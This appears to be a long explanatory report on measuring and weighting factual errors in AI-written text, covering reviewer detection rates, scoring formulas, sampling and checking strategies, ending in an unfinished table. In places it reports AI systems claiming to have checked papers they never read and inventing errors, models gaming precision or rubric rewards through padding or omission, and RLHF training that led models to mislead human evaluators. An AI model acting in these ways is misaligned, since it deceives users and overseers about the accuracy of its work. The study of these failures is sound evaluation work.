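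Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms on unaltered papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly wrong. But when the leading models flagged the mathematics, they were wrong 30% of the time in astrophysics papers and 67% of the time in machine learning papers.

An AI reviewer may also claim to have checked text that it never read. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemini 3.0 Pro could find planted errors in papers that it had to open through web links. The model found 18 of 30 in a small test but only 4 of 144 in a larger one, where it invented errors such as "telepathic squirrel". The paper describes this as a failure at large batch sizes, but the larger test used batches of eight papers, and the model had found 71% of the errors in a batch of seven. The model may simply have failed to open the files, as the paper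 acknowledges. In either case, a program could have caught the invented errors by searching each paper for the words that the model claimed to have found.

### When writer and reviewer share the same gaps

Checking every claim helps less if the reviewer shares the writer's gaps in knowledge. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice tests. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If every question had four equally tempting options, the figure would be about 33%. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between different kinds of AI judges, including judges from different companies, though they were grading, not fact-checking.

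Using a different model as the reviewer helps somewhat. *When Does a Second Model Help?* reports that the findings of two reviews overlapped by 52.2% when the same model wrote both, and by 37% to 46% when different models did. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times added nothing.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures. If the 11 systems in Litvak's main comparison had missed errors independently, fewer than one error in a thousand would have escaped them all. Some errors are evidently hard for every system. The systems may lack the same facts, but an omission is also hard to catch because it leaves no sentence to check.

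Kim and colleagues also found that AI reviewers' criticisms overlap more than human reviewers' do. They paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper. The two criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3% of pairs from two human reviewers. Part of this difference comes from the length of the reviews, because AI reviewers could raise at most five points and averaged 4.2, while human reviewers averaged 8.8. On those averages, each AI criticism had about 0.9 matches in another AI review and each human criticism had about 0.3 in another human review. That is about a threefold difference, compared with the sevenfold difference between the percentages.

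None of these results measures how often a reviewer model accepts a writer model's false background claims. Two models that don't know a fact may make different mistakes about it. Even one model's guesses can differ, as DeepSeek-V3's did about Adam Kalai's birthday, so repeating a question can reveal that the model is guessing. When neither model knows a fact, the reviewer is more likely to miss an error if both have learned the same popular misconception, or if the reviewer accepts any date that looks plausible.

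A reviewer that consults a source doesn't need to know the fact already. Lijo's reviewer was trained before the companies filed their figures, but it caught every planted error when it looked up all nine lines. Many background claims are harder to check this way because they come with no source, or with one the reviewer can't open.

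## How to weight peripheral errors in a score

An evaluator who knows how many central and peripheral errors a system makes, and how many of them reviewers catch, still has to decide how much weight to give each kind. Plain factual precision, the share of claims that the sources support, counts every error equally. Few people would defend lowering the score as much for a wrong opening year for the Mill Lane bridge as for a wrong repair cost.

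One of the two main views is that central errors should count more because they spoil the answer. The other is that each error should be weighted by the harm it does after review, which gives more weight to errors that nobody notices.

### Counting central errors more

People who ask a question mainly want the answer to be right. Ning and colleagues compare two answers to a question about China's largest ethnic minority. One wrongly names the Han, while the other correctly names the Zhuang but understates their population. Plain precision scores them about the same because each contains one false claim, even though the first answer is useless.

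The VITAL scores of Wanner and colleagues avoid this by counting only vital information. Vital precision is the share of an answer's vital claims that the sources support. A second score records whether the answer contains any unsupported vital claim. For vital recall, a model compiles a separate list of vital facts from source documents, and the score is the share of them that the answer includes. The table shows the results for single-answer questions, before and after GPT-4o removed or falsified the key fact.

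| Score | Ordinary answers | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain precision | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Vital precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with any unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Vital recall | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

Falsifying the key fact lowered plain precision by 6 percentage points and vital precision by 24. Much of this difference comes from the denominators. On average, the number of supported claims per answer fell from about 18.5 to 17.1, and the number of supported vital claims from about 3.1 to 2.3. The average answer lost roughly one supported claim on either count, but plain precision divides that loss by 22 claims and vital precision by fewer than five.

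The test therefore shows that vital precision is more sensitive to a key error, not that a key error does four times as much damage. Wanner and colleagues say that mistakes in vital information undermine trust more than other mistakes. This is plausible, but they didn't ask users, and they leave open where the weights should come from.

Vital precision also gives peripheral errors no weight at all. A bridge briefing with the wrong deadline for objections could get a perfect score. Graded weights are less drastic, and Ning and colleagues use them in a weighted version of precision:

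**weighted precision = total weight of the true claims ÷ total weight of all the claims**

Wanner and colleagues also tried ranking the claims and lowering the weight in equal steps down the list. If the top claim in a list of 22 has a weight of 22 and the last has a weight of 1, the top claim makes up about 9% of the total, compared with 4.5% under equal weighting, so a wrong answer would still lower the score only slightly. They left this version out of their main scores because it assumes that every claim matters more than the one below it, which is rarely true.

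### Counting the harm that gets through

The case for weighting errors by harm starts with how readers respond to them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) argues that the usual categories of AI error describe only the text, whereas harm depends on the reader's response. A false claim does less damage if the reader notices and discounts it than if the reader acts on it.

The same reasoning applies to reviewers. If a reviewer catches and corrects an error, it never reaches the reader. The expected harm from an error in a draft is therefore:

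**weight of an error = harm weight × (1 − detection rate)**

The harm weight measures how much damage an error does if reviewers miss it, compared with other kinds of error. Suppose a central error has a harm weight of 1 and a peripheral error 0.1, and reviewers catch 80% of central errors and 30% of peripheral ones. Multiplying each weight by the share of errors that reviewers miss gives 0.2 (1 × 0.2) for a central error and 0.07 (0.1 × 0.7) for a peripheral one. Allowing for review therefore raises the weight of a peripheral error from a tenth of a central error's to about a third.

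This formula is for drafts. Errors in a finished text have already been missed, so an evaluator should apply only the harm weight. Multiplying by the miss rate as well would discount them twice.

People who prefer to give central errors more weight can object that the formula scores the writer and the reviewer together. The same draft gets a better score if a careful colleague will read it. A company that compares models for thousands of unknown customers doesn't know how carefully those customers check. The formula also gives no weight to a caught error, although somebody has to spend time correcting it. A model could therefore make many central errors and still score well because people catch and correct them.

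These are good reasons not to use the formula to rank models in general. They matter less for an organisation that wants to know what errors reach its readers, since it can measure its own detection rates and add the cost of corrections.

### The engineering precedent

For decades, engineers have multiplied the severity of a failure by the chance of missing it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways a product or process could fail and rates each one, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three ratings gives a "risk priority number" between 1 and 1,000, and the team addresses the failures with the highest numbers first. *Fuzzy Risk Evaluation in Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* defines the third factor as the probability that nobody detects the failure in time, which corresponds to 1 − detection rate.

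The multiplication has many critics. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, point out that the ratings only rank failures. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as products, and 24 different sets of ratings all produce 60. With severity listed first, a failure rated 3, 8 and 8 scores 192, as does one rated 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point increases the first score to 256 but the second only to 216.

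Quality Digest (2020) gives an example that closely resembles the choice between central and peripheral errors. One failure could kill a customer, but inspectors catch it almost every time. Another is a minor annoyance that they rarely catch. Both score 240:

- **Lethal failure:** severity 10 × occurrence 8 × detection 3 = 240
- **Minor annoyance:** severity 3 × occurrence 8 × detection 10 = 240

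The car industry has since changed its method. AIAG (2019), an American industry group, published a joint handbook with its German counterpart. The handbook replaces the risk priority number with tables of "action priority", according to NCMEP's *New AIAG VDA FMEA Handbook Released*. These tables give the most weight to severity, then to occurrence, then to detection, according to Quality Digest. SAE International's *J1739* (2021), an engineering standard, also introduces the new method.

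The ratings can also be poor guesses. Two hospital teams rated failures in giving two antibiotics, and Shebl and colleagues compared their ratings with the hospitals' incident reports. Most of the teams' severity ratings were between 5 and 7, while staff had reported only minor harm or none. The teams hadn't listed omitted doses, the most common incidents on record. Only 22 incidents qualified for the comparison, and staff may not report everything, so the teams weren't necessarily wrong about severity. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022), which applies FMEA to medical AI, calls the product of the ratings a "rather uncertain figure of merit".

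The mathematical objection applies to ratings, not to measured quantities. A reviewer who misses 70% of errors misses 3.5 times as many as one who misses 20%. If the harm weights are also proportional to a measured quantity, such as hours wasted or money lost, the product is the expected harm. The tie in Quality Digest's example would then disappear, because a death is far more than 10/3 times as bad as an annoyance. But an evaluator who picks harm weights from a ten-point scale still faces all the problems of the risk priority number.

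### A worked comparison

The choice of weights can decide which of two systems looks better. Suppose that systems A and B each write a text with 20 central and 80 peripheral claims, and that these invented figures are typical of their work:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| False central claims | 1 | 2 |
| False peripheral claims | 12 | 2 |
| Plain precision | 87% | 96% |
| Precision on central claims | 95% | 90% |

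Plain precision favours B, and precision on central claims favours A. To compare the harm, let a central error count as 1 and a peripheral error as w. If nobody reviews the texts, the totals are:

- **A:** 1 + 12w
- **B:** 2 + 2w

B makes one more central error than A and ten fewer peripheral ones, so B does less harm if ten peripheral errors are worse than one central error. If a central error has weight 1 and a peripheral error has weight w, this means 2 + 2w < 1 + 12w, or w > 1/10.

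Now suppose that reviewers catch 80% of the central errors and 30% of the peripheral ones, so 20% and 70% escape:

- **A:** 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 12w = 0.2 + 8.4w
- **B:** 0.2 × 2 + 0.7 × 2w = 0.4 + 1.4w

B does less harm when 0.4 + 1.4w < 0.2 + 8.4w, which simplifies to w > 1/35. The table gives the totals for three values of w.

| Harm of a peripheral error (w) | Without review | After review |
|---|---|---|
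| 1/100 | A 1.12, B 2.02: A is better | A 0.28, B 0.41: A is better |
| 1/20 | A 1.60, B 2.10: A is better | A 0.62, B 0.47: B is better |
| 1/5 | A 3.40, B 2.40: B is better | A 1.88, B 0.68: B is better |

If w is between 1/35 and 1/10, the better system depends on whether anybody reviews the texts. An organisation could therefore choose A after testing raw drafts, then publish texts that do more harm than B's would have done.

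The threshold moves because reviewers catch the two kinds of error at different rates. If they caught 80% of both, less harm would escape, but the threshold would stay at 1/10. With the rates that Baker and Wagner measured, 80% for main clauses and 69% for subordinate clauses, it would be 1/15.5. The invented rates of 80% and 30% therefore move the threshold further than the best experimental evidence would justify.

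### How much harm peripheral errors do

No published study seems to have measured w. The closest evidence covers parts of the question, such as whether errors in details persist and how many errors could change a decision.

A wrong detail, such as a wrong deadline, can do harm in the text where it first appears. It can also do harm later, if another writer copies it into a text where it matters more. For example, an AI model might copy a wrong opening year from the bridge briefing into the heritage application.

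In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) studied this kind of reuse in small simulated communities where AI models wrote short articles from conflicting accounts. Liu made a false version of each of 12 facts by changing one detail, usually a date, place or count. In one false version, a NASA briefing on Mars took place in Houston instead of Washington. The models kept receiving six items with the false version and two with the true one. After two rounds, each community split into two branches. In one branch, the models also received the articles from the previous round, and in the other they received more outside material instead.

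By the fifth round, the complete false claim appeared in 92 of 96 articles in the branches that reused articles and 85 of 96 in the others, a difference of 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 13.5). Fewer articles in the reuse branches endorsed the claim (14 against 22), though that difference could be due to chance. Articles often attributed the false claim to other people, which still passes it on to the next writer. For example, one said that "most community posts" placed the briefing in Houston, then mentioned Washington as an alternative.

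Liu then replaced the false detail in some of the earlier articles with a vaguer phrase, such as "in one location". This made little difference. In the second of two samples, 36 of 48 new articles repeated the false claim without rejecting it, whether or not Liu had edited the earlier ones. The writers could still get the false version from the outside material.

The study shows that false details can persist, but it provides limited evidence about the harm they cause. False accounts outnumbered true ones three to one by design, so the high totals don't show what happens when most sources are right. Also, nobody acted on the articles. Correcting one text may do little when an error is already common elsewhere, but it could do much more in a case Liu didn't test, where a model has just invented the detail and no other source contains it.

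The usual reply is that many such errors don't change any decision. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 orthodontic questions to five AI models. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%) contained an error that Allaf and Ozcan thought could alter a patient's treatment. References that their software couldn't verify were by far the most common problem. The models also differed much less in their rates of errors that could alter treatment, which appeared in 10% to 16% of each model's answers, than in their overall hallucination rates, which ranged from 73% to 100%.

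The size of this gap depends on a judgement about harm. No clinician acted on any of the answers, and Allaf and Ozcan judged that a false reference hinders checking but doesn't change treatment. Across the six definitions of a consequential error they tried, the share of answers with any hallucination was 2.1 to 7.9 times the share with a consequential one. On the broadest definition, more than 40% of the answers were consequential. The questions were also unusual because 45 of them mentioned something that doesn't exist, and 60 of the 65 consequential answers were responses to those questions.

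*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* also supports the reply. It examined GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 summaries of 100 hospital visits and found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average.

A can still be the worse choice when most peripheral errors are harmless and their average weight is low. Suppose that 11 of every 12 peripheral errors are harmless and the twelfth, such as a wrong deadline, is as bad as a central error. The average peripheral error is then 1/12 as bad as a central one. That is below 1/10, so A is better if nobody reviews the texts, but it is well above 1/35, so B is better after review.

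### What to report

An evaluator can combine the errors into one weighted score, report separate error rates for central and peripheral claims, or report the share of texts that contain any serious error. The table shows the result of each option for A and B if every text looks like the one in the example and only central errors are serious.

| Report | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted harm per text, w = 1/20, no review | 1.6 | 2.1 |
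| Central error rate | 5% | 10% |
| Peripheral error rate | 15% | 2.5% |
| Texts with a serious error | 100% | 100% |

A single weighted score is convenient for choosing a system or training a model because it always produces a ranking. But a reader who sees only the scores 1.6 and 2.1 can't tell that a different weight would reverse the order.

Reporting separate rates lets readers apply their own weights and see differences that are not visible in an overall rate. In *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1 both failed 7.6% of the medical evaluations overall. Gemini was better at recognising rare diseases (6.1% failures against 9.1%), and DeepSeek was less prone to fixing on a first impression (6.9% against 9.7%). But each difference comes from only two evaluations out of about 70, so it could easily be chance.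 Splitting the results leaves fewer cases for each rate, so the report should give the counts.

**The share of texts with a serious error** is close to what an editor needs to know before publishing. It also best exposed false answers in the VITAL test, where it rose from 45% to 90%. However, it can't distinguish a text with one serious error from a text with five, so A and B tie. It also rises with the number of claims in a text, as the figures for GPT-5.5 showed.

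"Serious" also needs a definition. For most purposes, the better rule is that an error is serious if it reverses the conclusion or would change what a likely reader does. The wrong deadline would then count, although it is peripheral. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), which compares AI-written papers with the originals, grades false claims by type instead. Wrong numbers, fabricated results and incorrect descriptions of methods are major, while overly strong generalisations and imprecise wording are minor. That rule treats a wrong figure in the background section as more serious than a conclusion that goes too far.

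Errors of the same kind can also differ in severity. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) had AI judges score the answers of 21 open-weight models from 0 (correct) to 4 (fabrication). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors in 58.6% of answers. According to the curves Wang fitted to the more severe errors, each extra point of severity made errors about 13 times rarer for Ministral but only 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek. The judges agreed only moderately, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but models with the same error rate can still do different amounts of harm.

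For most purposes, an evaluator should report the separate rates first, then the share of texts with a serious error. A weighted score can be a useful addition if the evaluator also reports the weight at which the ranking changes.

### How a system can game the score

Padding improves any score that divides errors by claims. If A added 225 true but trivial claims, such as "Mill Lane is a road", its plain precision would rise from 87% to 96%, the same as B's, without correcting any of its 13 errors. Weighting reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. If peripheral claims counted a tenth as much as central ones, the same padding would raise A's weighted precision from 92% to 96%.

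Padding doesn't raise vital precision, provided that the labeller doesn't mark the padding as vital. Jiang and colleagues' filter for obvious and repeated claims also helps. They warn that rewarding an answer for its number of facts isn't a reliable check, because obvious facts add to the count without making the answer more complete. Counting errors per text instead of per claim removes the benefit of padding.

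But counting errors per text rewards leaving things out. If A deleted all 80 peripheral claims, its errors would fall from 13 to one and its plain precision would rise to 95%, but the text would no longer tell the town's residents the deadline for their objections.

Models do learn this shortcut. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that a model trained to raise its factual precision learned to write much shorter, less detailed answers. One correct fact gives the same perfect precision as 50 and is much easier to produce. The paper's reward therefore covers detail and relevance as well as precision. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adds recall, the share of relevant facts that an answer includes, to its training target.

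An evaluator can do the same. Jafari and colleagues weight each reference fact by its importance:

**weighted recall = total importance of the reference facts included ÷ total importance of all the reference facts**

In the VITAL test, removing the key fact barely changed plain or vital precision, but it cut vital recall from 52.4% to 27.5%. Precision alone, even on the most important claims, can't detect a missing answer.

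Rewarding recall too strongly can bring back the padding. Jafari and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the longest answers to one set of questions and had the highest recall of six models, at 44.4%, but also the lowest precision, at 28.6%. GPT-4o mini had almost the same recall (42.6%) with fewer claims and a precision of 38.6%, so a system doesn't have to be long-winded to be complete. (Recall here gives equal weight to every fact.)

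Automatic scorers may also respond to wording instead of facts. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) describes a test that any evaluator could copy. The test adds a sentence with no new facts, such as "The summary entails information in the document", and checks whether the score goes up.

### When the weights are uncertain

Evaluators often choose weights by intuition. *Beyond Facts* (2025), which scores how well models follow the different parts of a request, gave mandatory parts a weight of 3, important parts 2 and optional parts 1. It then tested how other weights affected the match between its scores and human judgements. This check is sensible, but human ratings may not measure harm, because raters can overlook the same errors as other readers.

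Even the number of levels on a scale can change the results. When Wang merged nine severity levels into seven, the ranking of models by how quickly severe errors became rarer correlated at only 0.43 with the original ranking. With five levels, the correlation was 0.16. A ranking that depends this much on the scale isn't a sound basis for choosing a system.

Asking people for a ratio is easier than asking them for a score out of ten. An evaluator could ask the council's staff how many wrong opening years they would accept to avoid one wrong construction cost, then ask the same about wrong deadlines. The answers will probably differ so much that deadlines and inconsequential dates need separate weights, even though both are peripheral.

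The detection rates are also uncertain. With 40 independent planted errors of each kind, the peripheral rate of 30% has the 14-point margin calculated earlier, and the central rate of 80% has a margin of about 12 points. The threshold for A and B ranges only from 1/42 to 1/28 when the peripheral rate varies within its margin, but from about 1/88 to 1/22 when the central rate does. The central rate has a larger effect because only 20% of central errors go undetected, so a few points change that share by a large proportion. An organisation that wants a more precise threshold should therefore start by measuring its central detection rate more precisely.

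The evaluator can then compare the threshold with the range of harm weights that people consider reasonable. If people think a peripheral error does between 1/20 and 1/5 as much harm as a central one, B does less harm after review at every weight in that range, even if the central rate is off by the full 12 points. If their range is 1/100 to 1/5, the evaluator can't tell from the data which system is better.

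## How to divide checking between central and peripheral claims

Few reviewers have time to check every claim thoroughly, and which ones they should check depends on their aim. To remove as much harm as possible, a reviewer should start with the claims where a minute of checking prevents the most harm. To estimate how often claims are wrong, the reviewer needs a random sample, because checking only the riskiest claims usually makes the error rate look too high. A random sample is less useful for reducing harm because it consists mostly of claims that hardly matter.

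### Ranking claims by the harm a check prevents

To remove the most harm, rank the claims by:

**priority = harm weight × remaining chance of error ÷ cost of checking**

The remaining chance of error is the chance that a claim is still wrong after any review so far. In the 100-claim example, review reduced this chance from 10% to 2% for central claims and from 5% to 3.5% for peripheral ones.

If a central error does ten times as much harm as a peripheral one, another check on a central claim is worth 1 × 2% = 2%, and another check on a peripheral claim is worth 0.1 × 3.5% = 0.35%. The peripheral check should come first only if it takes less than about a sixth as long (0.35 ÷ 2 = 0.175), which is about two minutes when the central check takes 12.

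Before any review, the peripheral check would have had to take less than a twentieth as long as the central one, or 36 seconds. Ordinary review raises the threshold because it removes most of the central errors and leaves most of the peripheral ones. The threshold after review also depends on the example's invented detection rate of 30% for peripheral errors. If reviewers caught 69% of them, as Baker and Wagner's readers did in subordinate clauses, the threshold would be about a thirteenth.

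These are averages, so a reviewer should rank individual claims where possible. For example, a wrong deadline for objections might do as much harm as a wrong repair cost. If the two claims have equal harm weights, a 3.5% chance of error makes the deadline worth checking first, even if checking it takes one and a half times as long.

The rule assumes that the extra check would find the error. The remaining errors are the ones the first review missed, so rereading the text in the same way may find few of them. A second reading that would catch only a fifth of them is worth a fifth as much as a check that would catch them all. Opening the source is usually better, and you may be able to check several claims against one source.

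### When to stop

The ranking puts the checks in order but doesn't say how many to do. Lijo answers this with a model borrowed from search theory, in which each extra minute of checking is less likely to find an error than the one before. Checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above a threshold:

**threshold = average time to find an error ÷ (cost of an escaped error − cost of repairing it)**

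In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if it escapes, so the threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. The best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. A draft with a 10% chance of containing an error should get about 12 minutes of checking, and one with a 1% chance should get less than a minute. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after checking. In this model, a more accurate AI writer therefore saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the finished texts more accurate until its error rate falls below the threshold.

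If a missed peripheral error wastes only 60 minutes, the threshold rises to 10% (5 ÷ 50). A peripheral claim with a 5% chance of error is then not worth checking by hand. But if software could find the error in six seconds, the threshold would be 0.2%, and the same claim would be well worth checking.

### Checking the cheap items by machine

Software should therefore check every claim it can check easily, whatever its importance. It can look up whether references exist, recalculate sums, search a source for quoted words, and compare dates with a database. In the Mill Lane briefing, it could look for Harmon and Lyle (2009) and compare 14 March with the council's calendar. It couldn't determine whether a repair would last 10 years, so some of the time saved should go to checking that claim.

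The reference checker that Xu and colleagues built extracts the title from each reference and searches for it first among its saved results, then in academic databases, and then on the web. If it finds nothing, an AI model rereads the reference in case the software misread the title, and the search starts again. The tool accepts a reference if its title is more than 90% similar to one it has found, which allows for a difference of a word or two in a long title. Of the references from real papers, 0.4% scored 90% or lower, compared with 50.3% of those that AI models had produced.

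Simple tools are often good value. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests reference checkers, found that rule-based tools cost a fraction of a cent per reference, while AI models cost about a hundred times more. AI agents that search in several steps cost two to five times as much again, without a proportional improvement. But a very simple tool, which looked only at a reference's digital identifier, caught 57% of the easiest errors and about 10% of the harder ones.

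As with AI reviewers, most flags are false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a tool catches 90% of invented references and wrongly flags 0.4% of real ones. If 0.1% of 10,000 references are invented, it raises 9 correct flags and about 40 false ones. That is manageable when each flag takes a few minutes to check, and checking 49 references takes a person far less time than checking 10,000. But a flag alone is not enough reason to delete a reference.

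### When to trust, check or ignore a whole text

A reader can also decide not to use a text at all. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models this choice for research papers. A correct paper is worth V to the reader, an incorrect one does damage D, and checking costs c. The reader knows the author's reputation, which is the probability that the paper is correct. Provided that checking isn't too expensive, the best policy is to:

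- ignore the paper if that probability is below c ÷ V
- trust it without checking if the probability is at least 1 − c ÷ D
- check it if the probability is in between.

Suppose a correct text saves a reader 60 minutes, an incorrect one wastes 120, and checking takes 12. The reader should ignore texts with less than a 20% chance of being correct, trust those with at least a 90% chance, and check the rest. If checking took 30 minutes, the reader would check only texts with a chance between 50% and 75%. If it took 40 minutes or more, no text would be worth checking.

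Kuhle worries that AI makes writing take less effort while readers' attention stays fixed. More papers then compete for the same attention, which raises the effective burden of checking, so readers ignore more unknown authors and stop checking established ones. This reverses if the effort of checking falls proportionally faster than the effort of writing, which is another argument for machine checks.

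The model treats a paper as either entirely right or entirely wrong and assumes that readers know each author's reliability. A real report can reach the right conclusion and still contain a wrong deadline, so trusting its conclusion is no reason to trust every claim in it.

### Sampling to estimate the error rate

A stratified random sample draws claims separately from the central and peripheral groups. The estimated overall error rate is the average of the two groups' error rates, weighted by each group's share of all claims.

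Suppose an organisation's reports contain 2,000 central and 8,000 peripheral claims, and an evaluator samples 200 of each after review. If 4 of the central claims are wrong (2%) and 7 of the peripheral ones (3.5%), the overall error rate is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 3.5% = 3.2%. Dividing 11 errors by 400 claims gives 2.75%, which is too low because central claims make up half the sample but only a fifth of all claims.

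How best to divide the sample depends on what the evaluator wants to know. For the overall error rate, a standard result called Neyman allocation makes each group's sample proportional to:

**number of claims × √(error rate × (1 − error rate))**

Comparing the two error rates requires leaving out the number of claims, while estimating the total harm requires multiplying by the harm weight. The table shows how to divide 400 checks for each purpose, assuming error rates of 2% and 3.5% and that a central error is ten times as harmful as a peripheral one.

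| Purpose | Central claims | Peripheral claims |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the overall error rate | 64 | 336 |
| Compare the two error rates | 173 | 227 |
| Estimate the total harm | 262 | 138 |

The evaluator has to guess the error rates beforehand, so calculating the division very precisely is pointless. Sampling 200 central and 200 peripheral claims is a good compromise. It gives a usable estimate for each group and a margin of error of about 2.1 percentage points for the overall rate, compared with 1.7 for the best division. Showing that an error rate of 3.5% is really higher than one of 2% would take nearly 1,900 claims of each kind.

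If none of n randomly sampled claims is wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence (the rule of three). Finding no errors in 60 claims is therefore consistent with an error rate of up to about 5%. A sample of 60 would contain no errors 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰) if 5% of all claims were wrong, and about 30% of the time if 2% were.

The rule also gives the number of drafts that must be checked before less checking is justified. Lijo calculates that showing an error rate below 0.85% requires checking 352 drafts and finding no errors in any of them.

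The rule of three applies to samples from a large batch. For a single text, Bańka and Chudziak calculate how many randomly chosen claims a reviewer must check to be 80% or 90% sure that it has no errors. They assume the text is equally likely to have no false claims or exactly two. To be 80% sure, the reviewer must check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80, and find no errors. For 90%, the reviewer must check 7 out of 10, or 53 out of 80.

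A few random checks can warn an editor that a draft is careless, but they can't certify that it is free of errors. If an 80-claim text is equally likely to contain no false claims or 16, and five randomly chosen claims all turn out to be true, the probability that the text has no false claims rises from 50% to about 76%.

### Why some checks should be unpredictable

Ranking claims by priority has a side effect. A writer who learns that reviewers never reach the low-ranked claims has no reason to verify them. Random checks remove this incentive if:

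**chance of a check × penalty > effort saved**

Suppose verifying a claim takes a writer 5 minutes, and each unverified claim that a reviewer finds adds 100 minutes of work for the writer. If reviewers check 10% of claims at random, skipping a verification saves 5 minutes but adds 10 on average, so verifying is the better choice. If they check only 3%, skipping adds only 3 minutes on average, so it saves time overall.

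The reviewer has to be able to tell when the writer hasn't verified a claim. If the penalty applied only to false claims, and 10% of unverified claims were false, the expected penalty for skipping verification would fall from 10 minutes to one with 10% of claims checked. Reviewers would then have to check more than half the claims to deter skipping. Asking writers to record a source for each claim avoids this problem, because reviewers can tell from a missing or irrelevant source that nobody verified the claim, even if it is true.

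The penalty should also grow with the number of unverified claims found. Skipping 80 claims saves 400 minutes, so a single 100-minute penalty for the whole text wouldn't discourage it.

Reviewers should draw the sample after the writer hands in the text and give every claim some chance of selection. If writers know in advance which eight claims a reviewer will check, they can verify those eight and skip the other 72. Trusted writers need random checks too, because readers are most likely to accept their work without checking it.

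An AI model already in use doesn't respond to a penalty in this way. A check affects how it writes later only if somebody uses the result to train it or change its instructions.

### Does training move errors to unchecked claims?

Developers often train models to produce answers that human or AI graders approve of. If the graders ignore background claims, training does little to reward accuracy in those claims. There is little direct evidence that this moves errors into peripheral claims. No published study seems to have compared error rates in checked and unchecked claims before and after such training.

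The closest parallel to leaving peripheral claims unchecked is a programming experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Each problem had an average of about 34 tests. Human evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding the model for passing just the two easiest. After training, evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs, but hardly any more were correct. They also accepted wrong programs 18.3 points more often. Some of these wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but failed others. The models were small and are now old, and a failed test is only loosely comparable to a false background claim.

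Training can also make the remaining errors harder to notice. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), ten people judged false descriptions of images. They caught 70% of the original model's errors and 60% of those from a version trained only for accuracy, though with 100 descriptions per model, that difference could be chance. They caught 77.2% of the errors from a version whose training penalised hard-to-spot errors more heavily.

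Training for accuracy also reduced the error rate on the study's test questions from 39% to 23%. If people missed errors in those answers as often as in the descriptions, the share of answers with an undetected error would fall from about 12% (39% × 0.3) to 9% (23% × 0.4). For the version trained with the extra penalty, the share would be about 5%.

Better evidence about unchecked content comes from training with rubrics, which are lists of points that a good answer should cover. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using rubrics with about 90% of their weight on including the listed content and 9% on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Three AI judges who didn't see the rubrics rated the answers before and after training on a seven-point scale. Completeness rose by 1.07 points and factual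 correctness fell by 0.85, while the answers became nearly three times as long.

The model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims, which explains much of what looks like errors moving to where the rubric didn't check. For the same question, higher rubric scores went with more claims (a correlation of 0.42) and more wrong claims (0.18), but were almost unrelated to the error rate per claim (−0.03).

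Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Eat Your Precision* that training on rubric coverage cut the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct from 46.6% to 25.5%. When the reward also covered every sentence's necessity and accuracy, the share rose to 53.2%. Because the measure combines the two, it doesn't show how much of the change came from accuracy.

Rewarding a model directly for accuracy can lead it to pad its writing. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) retrained one model with five published methods for improving accuracy, and none significantly improved on the original model overall. One method rewarded any claim that the evidence supported, relevant or not, and the model trained with it included irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies.

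*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of 58 studies, concludes that whether a model can exploit a checker's errors matters more than how often they occur. If a model can learn what a checker misses, changing what gets checked should help. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tried a form of this by ignoring a random part of each rubric at every training step. In its largest science experiment, the score from a stronger AI judge fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric, and still fell 16.4 points when about half the criteria were left out at each step.

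### A plan for a 100-claim report

Suppose a reviewer has three hours to check a report with 20 central and 80 peripheral claims. As before, 10% of the central claims and 5% of the peripheral ones are false. Five of the peripheral claims are deadlines or instructions that somebody may act on, so an error in one of them is as harmful as an error in a central claim. Software can check another 30, and the remaining 45 are ordinary background. The figures in this example are invented.

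| Claims | Number | Harm weight | Chance of error | Minutes per claim | Priority | Minutes planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
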